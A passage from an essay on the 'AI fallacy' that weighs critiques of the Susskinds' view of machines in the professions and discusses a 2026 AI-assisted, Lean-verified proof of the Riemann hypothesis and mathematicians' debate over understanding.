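The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner does not commit the fallacy. Gardner (2016) accepts in *Is There a Future for the Professions?* that a digital lawyer may one day outdo David Boies, one of America's best-known litigators, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He also agrees with the Susskinds that professionals deal with uncertainty. But he describes professional work as making "complex technical and ethical decisions under conditions of uncertainty", and the Susskinds' answer leaves out the ethical decisions.

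Gardner finds the book's forecast too much "an exercise in rational deduction", with no history or culture in it. Countries disagree about privacy, anonymity and criticism of the government, so he thinks it naive to expect a professional algorithm designed in Silicon Valley to work equally well everywhere. He isn't persuaded by the Susskinds' treatment of trust either. They point out that people use Khan Academy's online lessons without a human teacher they know, and he replies that a gifted teacher made those lessons and earned his students' trust. Gardner also blames professionals themselves, listing their greed for money among the causes of their decline.

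### The Susskinds' replies

Richard Susskind answers by starting from what patients and clients want. In *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (2018), he recalls telling two thousand neurosurgeons that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons. He asks readers to imagine an affordable vaccine that prevented all cancers. Nobody would restrict it to protect the careers of cancer specialists.

He applies the same thinking to courts. He says a robot that could argue a case before a judge is "light years" away, but online courts can do without the speeches. The parties submit their evidence and arguments electronically, and a human judge sends back a binding decision. This is a strong reply to lawyers who feel safe because no machine could do what they do in a courtroom, but a weaker one to Pasquale, because a human still does the judging, which is where values conflict.

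The vaccine example is similarly limited, because it relies on everyone agreeing that preventing cancer is good. In Pasquale's examples, people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Richard says that litigants want their disputes resolved "fairly and with finality". But fairness depends partly on how a court reaches its decision, including whether it heard both sides, so he cannot treat it as an outcome that any process might deliver.

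He admits three limitations. Some ways of working may be valuable in themselves, although he struggles to think of any. A new system may not last if it depends on the old one for its inputs, which is a real concern for networks that learn from doctors' labels. And what clients want may not be what they need. He calls these qualifications "peripheral", but the last one is close to Pasquale's main objection. If clients don't always know what they need, somebody has to help them work it out, which is part of why they go to professionals.

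The Susskinds' argument about access is stronger. Most people cannot afford a first-rate lawyer or doctor, so it is often fair to compare a machine with no help at all. Pasquale is sceptical even here. He expects that a person who sues a large corporation with an app will lose to its human lawyers, and that wealthy firms will keep the most powerful tools. The Susskinds share some of this worry and warn that technology companies could become the new gatekeepers of expertise. But the other side's lawyers hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether a landlord's letter is lawful.

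The Susskinds also ask whether there are things machines ought not to do even if they can. They doubt that people would be comfortable with a machine passing life sentences or deciding to turn off life support, and they call for public debate about where to draw the line. Pasquale complains that they raise the question hurriedly at the end of their book and would like to believe such dilemmas are rare, when medicine is full of them. By raising the question, they accept that a machine should not necessarily be given a task just because it does it better.

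Daniel has since taken this much further, and now argues that some work would remain for people even if machines could do every economically useful task more productively, partly because of what he calls preference limits and moral limits. Preference limits apply where people would rather have a human do something. His example is chess, which has become more popular since computers overtook the best players, and people still want to watch humans compete. Dying patients may likewise want good care and also somebody who feels for them. Moral limits apply where people think a human ought to do the task, perhaps because only a human can take responsibility for it. He includes the work of making sure that an advanced AI system acts on human values, which is a large-scale form of task definition.

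This concedes much of what Pasquale and Gardner were asking for, but Daniel doesn't accept that the limits will last. He doubts that people will always insist on a human doctor, however good the alternative becomes. He also responds to the demand for reasons by arguing that doctors pressed to explain a diagnosis end up appealing to intuition, so machines may eventually give better explanations. They may, but a patient who wants someone to answer for a mistake is asking for more than an explanation.

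On his account, whether a moral limit survives depends on why people hold it. Someone who wants a doctor to make the decision about life support because doctors currently make fewer mistakes should change their mind if machines start making fewer than doctors do, but someone who thinks only a human being may make that decision, whatever the results, has no such reason to.

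## Language models and mathematical proof: machines trained on human work

Deep Blue searched chess positions and the Stanford network learned from photographs, so it is easy to accept that neither worked as a human expert does. It is harder to tell whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including textbooks, court judgments and proofs, and many write out their reasoning in words before they answer. If they succeed because they have learned to think as people do, the Susskinds' account of machines that work differently doesn't fit today's most capable AI.

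### Three ways to copy an expert

"Copying human thinking" can mean at least three things:

- encoding stated rules, as Richard Susskind did when he turned Capper's explanations into a decision tree;
- imitating output, which means learning to produce what people produce, however they came to produce it;
- reproducing the mental process that led an expert to the answer.

Language models imitate human output, using a basic method that Felin and Holweg describe in *Theory Is All You Need*. Software splits the training text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, using a mechanism called attention to account for context. After "The cat sat on the", a trained model gives "mat" a much higher probability than "treaty", although nobody gave it rules of grammar.

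The Susskinds define the AI fallacy in terms of "thinking processes", so a model could learn everything it knows from experts' writing and still be a counterexample to the assumption, as long as it reaches its answers in a different way from the experts.

Output and process are harder to separate in text, though, than they were with moles. A dermatologist's label gives only a diagnosis, but a worked solution sets out steps, and a model that learns to write such steps may pick up some of the method. However, a finished proof is a poor record of how somebody found it, because it leaves out the false starts. The reasoning a model writes out is also output, and it may not match the calculations that produced it.

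In his January 2026 lecture, Daniel Susskind placed current AI in the pragmatist tradition that began with Deep Blue. His main example was ImageNet, an annual contest in identifying the objects in pictures. In 2015 the winning system beat humans for the first time, with 96% accuracy, by finding statistical patterns in labelled images rather than mimicking human vision.

The pragmatist label suits the companies that build language models, since they use whatever works. But we can learn little from it about how the models themselves think, because a pragmatist would copy human thought if that turned out to be the best method.

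Felin and Holweg think that people and language models have little in common. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by the age of five. They estimate that the largest models in early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, some 350,000 times as much. Children also learn mostly from speech, which is repetitive and tied to what people around them are doing, while models learn mostly from edited prose.

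Others see more similarity. Alan Turing compared an infant's brain to a notebook with "lots of blank sheets", which teaching fills in, and thought a machine could learn in a similar way. Felin and Holweg themselves list many scientists who regard the brain as a kind of computer. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers language models already intelligent.

The figures on children are good evidence that models learn differently from people, but weaker evidence about how models work once trained. Someone who learned French from a grammar book and someone who grew up in Lyon also learned it differently, but we can't tell from that alone how differently they now understand a sentence. Whether trained models work like people is still an open question, but the Susskinds' basic argument doesn't depend on the answer, because Deep Blue had already refuted the general premise.

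### Kissinger, Chomsky and the reviewers

In *How to Think About AI*, Richard Susskind argues that people who use these systems don't need to settle the question either. Open Legal Blog Archive quotes him as saying that machines "don't need to copy us to deliver the outcomes" that clients want. He makes this point by contrasting Kissinger, who thinks about outcomes, with Chomsky, who thinks about process.

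The contrast is a little unfair to Chomsky. He studies language because he thinks it can be a "window into the mind", and he may learn little about the mind from a machine that writes well by some other process, even if a lawyer finds it useful. He would make a mistake close to the AI fallacy only if he concluded that such a machine must be bad at the lawyer's work.

That conclusion is common among lawyers, according to Michael Cross, who reviewed the book in the *Law Gazette*. He says that a little technical knowledge, such as that generative AI is "simply a glorified text-prediction engine", helps them reach what Richard calls "not-us thinking", the belief that AI will transform everyone's work except their own. Text prediction roughly describes how language models begin their training. It was also roughly true that Deep Blue only searched through positions, but knowing that didn't help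 predict who would win at chess.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025) found caveats throughout and advised reading it with care, though the review swaps the two men, making Chomsky the one who looks at outcomes. Janet Abbate, a historian of computing, was much harsher in the journal *Metascience*. Naughton (2026), in *Abbate on Susskind on AI*, quotes her conclusion that the book is "full of contradictions", aware of AI's shortcomings yet uncritical of its promise to save humanity. She also complains that it never prompts readers to imagine AI designed differently, or controlled by anything other than "giant, unaccountable corporations".

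Abbate's complaint about control is a problem for outcome-thinking, though not for the Susskinds' argument about the AI fallacy. Judging a system by its outcomes requires choosing which outcomes count, and if a few companies design all the systems, they will make much of that choice. Pasquale's point that professionals help decide what the task is raises the same problem.

Outcome-thinkers can also read too much into a single result. In 2011 Watson, an IBM computer system, beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The philosopher John Searle replied that Watson didn't know it had won, which may well be true but doesn't change the result. A better reason for caution is that Watson's skill at quizzes wasn't evidence that it would be useful in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent more than $60 million on a project to have Watson advise on cancer treatment, then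 shelved it without bringing it into clinical use.

### Can prediction lead to anything new?

Felin and Holweg doubt machines for a more specific reason, arguing that an AI system predicts from past data and so is "largely backward-looking and imitative". People can form a theory that goes beyond the data, or even against it, and then run experiments to produce the data they lack. Felin and Holweg use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for this gap between what someone believes and what the evidence so far supports. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Nobody could have predicted the first aeroplane's success from records of earlier aeroplanes, because there were none.

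They conclude that AI will not replace human decision-making under uncertainty. If their only argument were that machines and people think differently, they would be committing the AI fallacy. But they also argue that prediction cannot generate genuine novelty, and that claim can be tested.

The results of 2026 count heavily against it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes six months in which OpenAI resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, then released 706 significant results at once. No model could have copied these solutions from its training text, because nobody had found them. By late November there was also a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In March, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said that proving it would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between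 distant areas.

Part of Felin and Holweg's argument still holds, because mathematics is a field where machines can get new data unusually easily. One program can propose a proof and another can check at once whether it works. An aircraft designer has to build something and risk a crash, and a company testing a business strategy may wait years for the result.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

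Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The same function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime number, so it carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, every s at which the function equals zero has real part ½. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

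On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note about who did what. By his account, he and Claude combined two very different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and he guided the work to the right setting for the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

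The proof derives from a method that Stepanov used on a related problem, the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov's method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting each root as many times as it is repeated. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a root repeated ten times at every point of some set, the set can contain at most ten points. Repeated roots therefore give a tight limit on the number of points. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method didn't carry over to the original Riemann hypothesis.

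Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a function on another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over primes up to X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he added, "what else could it be?"

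Alpöge's account contains evidence both that Claude's thinking is human-like and that it isn't. The idea extends a human method, and an expert could see at once why it made sense. The rest of the argument looks like nothing a person would write. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He says he has not yet mastered large parts of the proof.

He published about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that tests each step against fixed logical rules. If one line proves that n is even, and an earlier theorem says that the square of every even number is even, the kernel will accept that n² is even, but it will reject a step that doesn't follow, however plausible it looks.

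A valid proof can prove the wrong statement, for example if someone gives the name "the Riemann hypothesis" to a trivial theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, to rule this out, volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted, and found that the two matched. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities certified the result the day after its release.

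Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that checks he ran on servers at the University of Waterloo also passed. They covered Alpöge's proof of the corresponding hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves exactly the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it the next day.

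None of these checks depends on who found the proof, or how. The way a mole classifier reached its answers was evidence about whether they would hold in another clinic, but a proof needs no such evidence because it already covers every case. Mathematics therefore suits outcome-thinking about as well as any field could, at least where the outcome is a true theorem.

The people who checked the proof do not discuss the AI fallacy, but their result refutes the argument that machines could never do expert mathematics because they cannot think like mathematicians. Either Claude does think like a mathematician, in which case a machine can reproduce expert thinking, or it doesn't, in which case a machine can do the work without reproducing that thinking. Because nobody knows which is true, the proof is a less direct counterexample to the fallacy than Deep Blue, whose builders could say exactly how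 it chose its moves.

A sceptic might reply that Claude had an expert's help. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) says that Alpöge may be better than anyone else at steering AI towards new theorems, but can't tell how much of his success comes from access to better models and more computing power. Lean can check the theorem but not the account of how it was discovered, which comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude. Still, if that account is even roughly right, Claude supplied the kind of idea that mathematicians used to think only they could have.

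Few people expected this so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was still in the 2040s as late as July and was around 2035 just before the announcement. Tao accepted that AI might one day help to prove the hypothesis, but his date was more than twenty years too late, so avoiding the AI fallacy does not make someone good at predicting dates.

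### What mathematicians want from a proof

Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

They argue that famous problems used to be a good proxy because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies announce results faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematics may gain many results whose truth few people can explain.

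Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of what people can learn from a problem without solving it. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that taking differences repeatedly in this way for nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot from trying, and he would not have tried if a machine had given him the answer.

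The declaration doesn't mention the AI fallacy, and its signatories don't commit it. They also aren't process-thinkers in Richard Susskind's sense, because they care about outcomes, but they want a different outcome from the one the companies are measuring. Richard told neurosurgeons that patients want health rather than neurosurgeons, and the medallists could likewise say that the goal of mathematics is understanding rather than theorems. The two cases differ because people have to understand a proof themselves, while a patient can regain health through someone else's work.

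In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and the human proof classifying the finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for producing papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what the profession chose to reward.

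Doğan is right about the incentives, but they don't show that the medallists are wrong about the goal. Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can accept a proof nobody fully understands, though in that case different people understood different parts. Soon after the Riemann announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

AI may also help people understand the proof, though no program can certify that they have understood it. Rubinstein has been using Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide for readers. His second draft, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, although a computer had certified the theorem within a day.

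Understanding is one of many goals that are hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

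Their distinction suggests where machines will succeed first, which the AI fallacy cannot do. It also matches two features that Daniel Susskind thinks make a task easier to automate: a clear goal and an easy way to tell whether the machine has reached it. People who disagree sharply about the Riemann proof still treat verification as important. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

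Kapoor and colleagues don't discuss the AI fallacy either, but a reader could easily commit it when interpreting their result. The reviewers found that these agents' papers were not good enough, which doesn't show that a machine would have to think like a scientist to write better papers.
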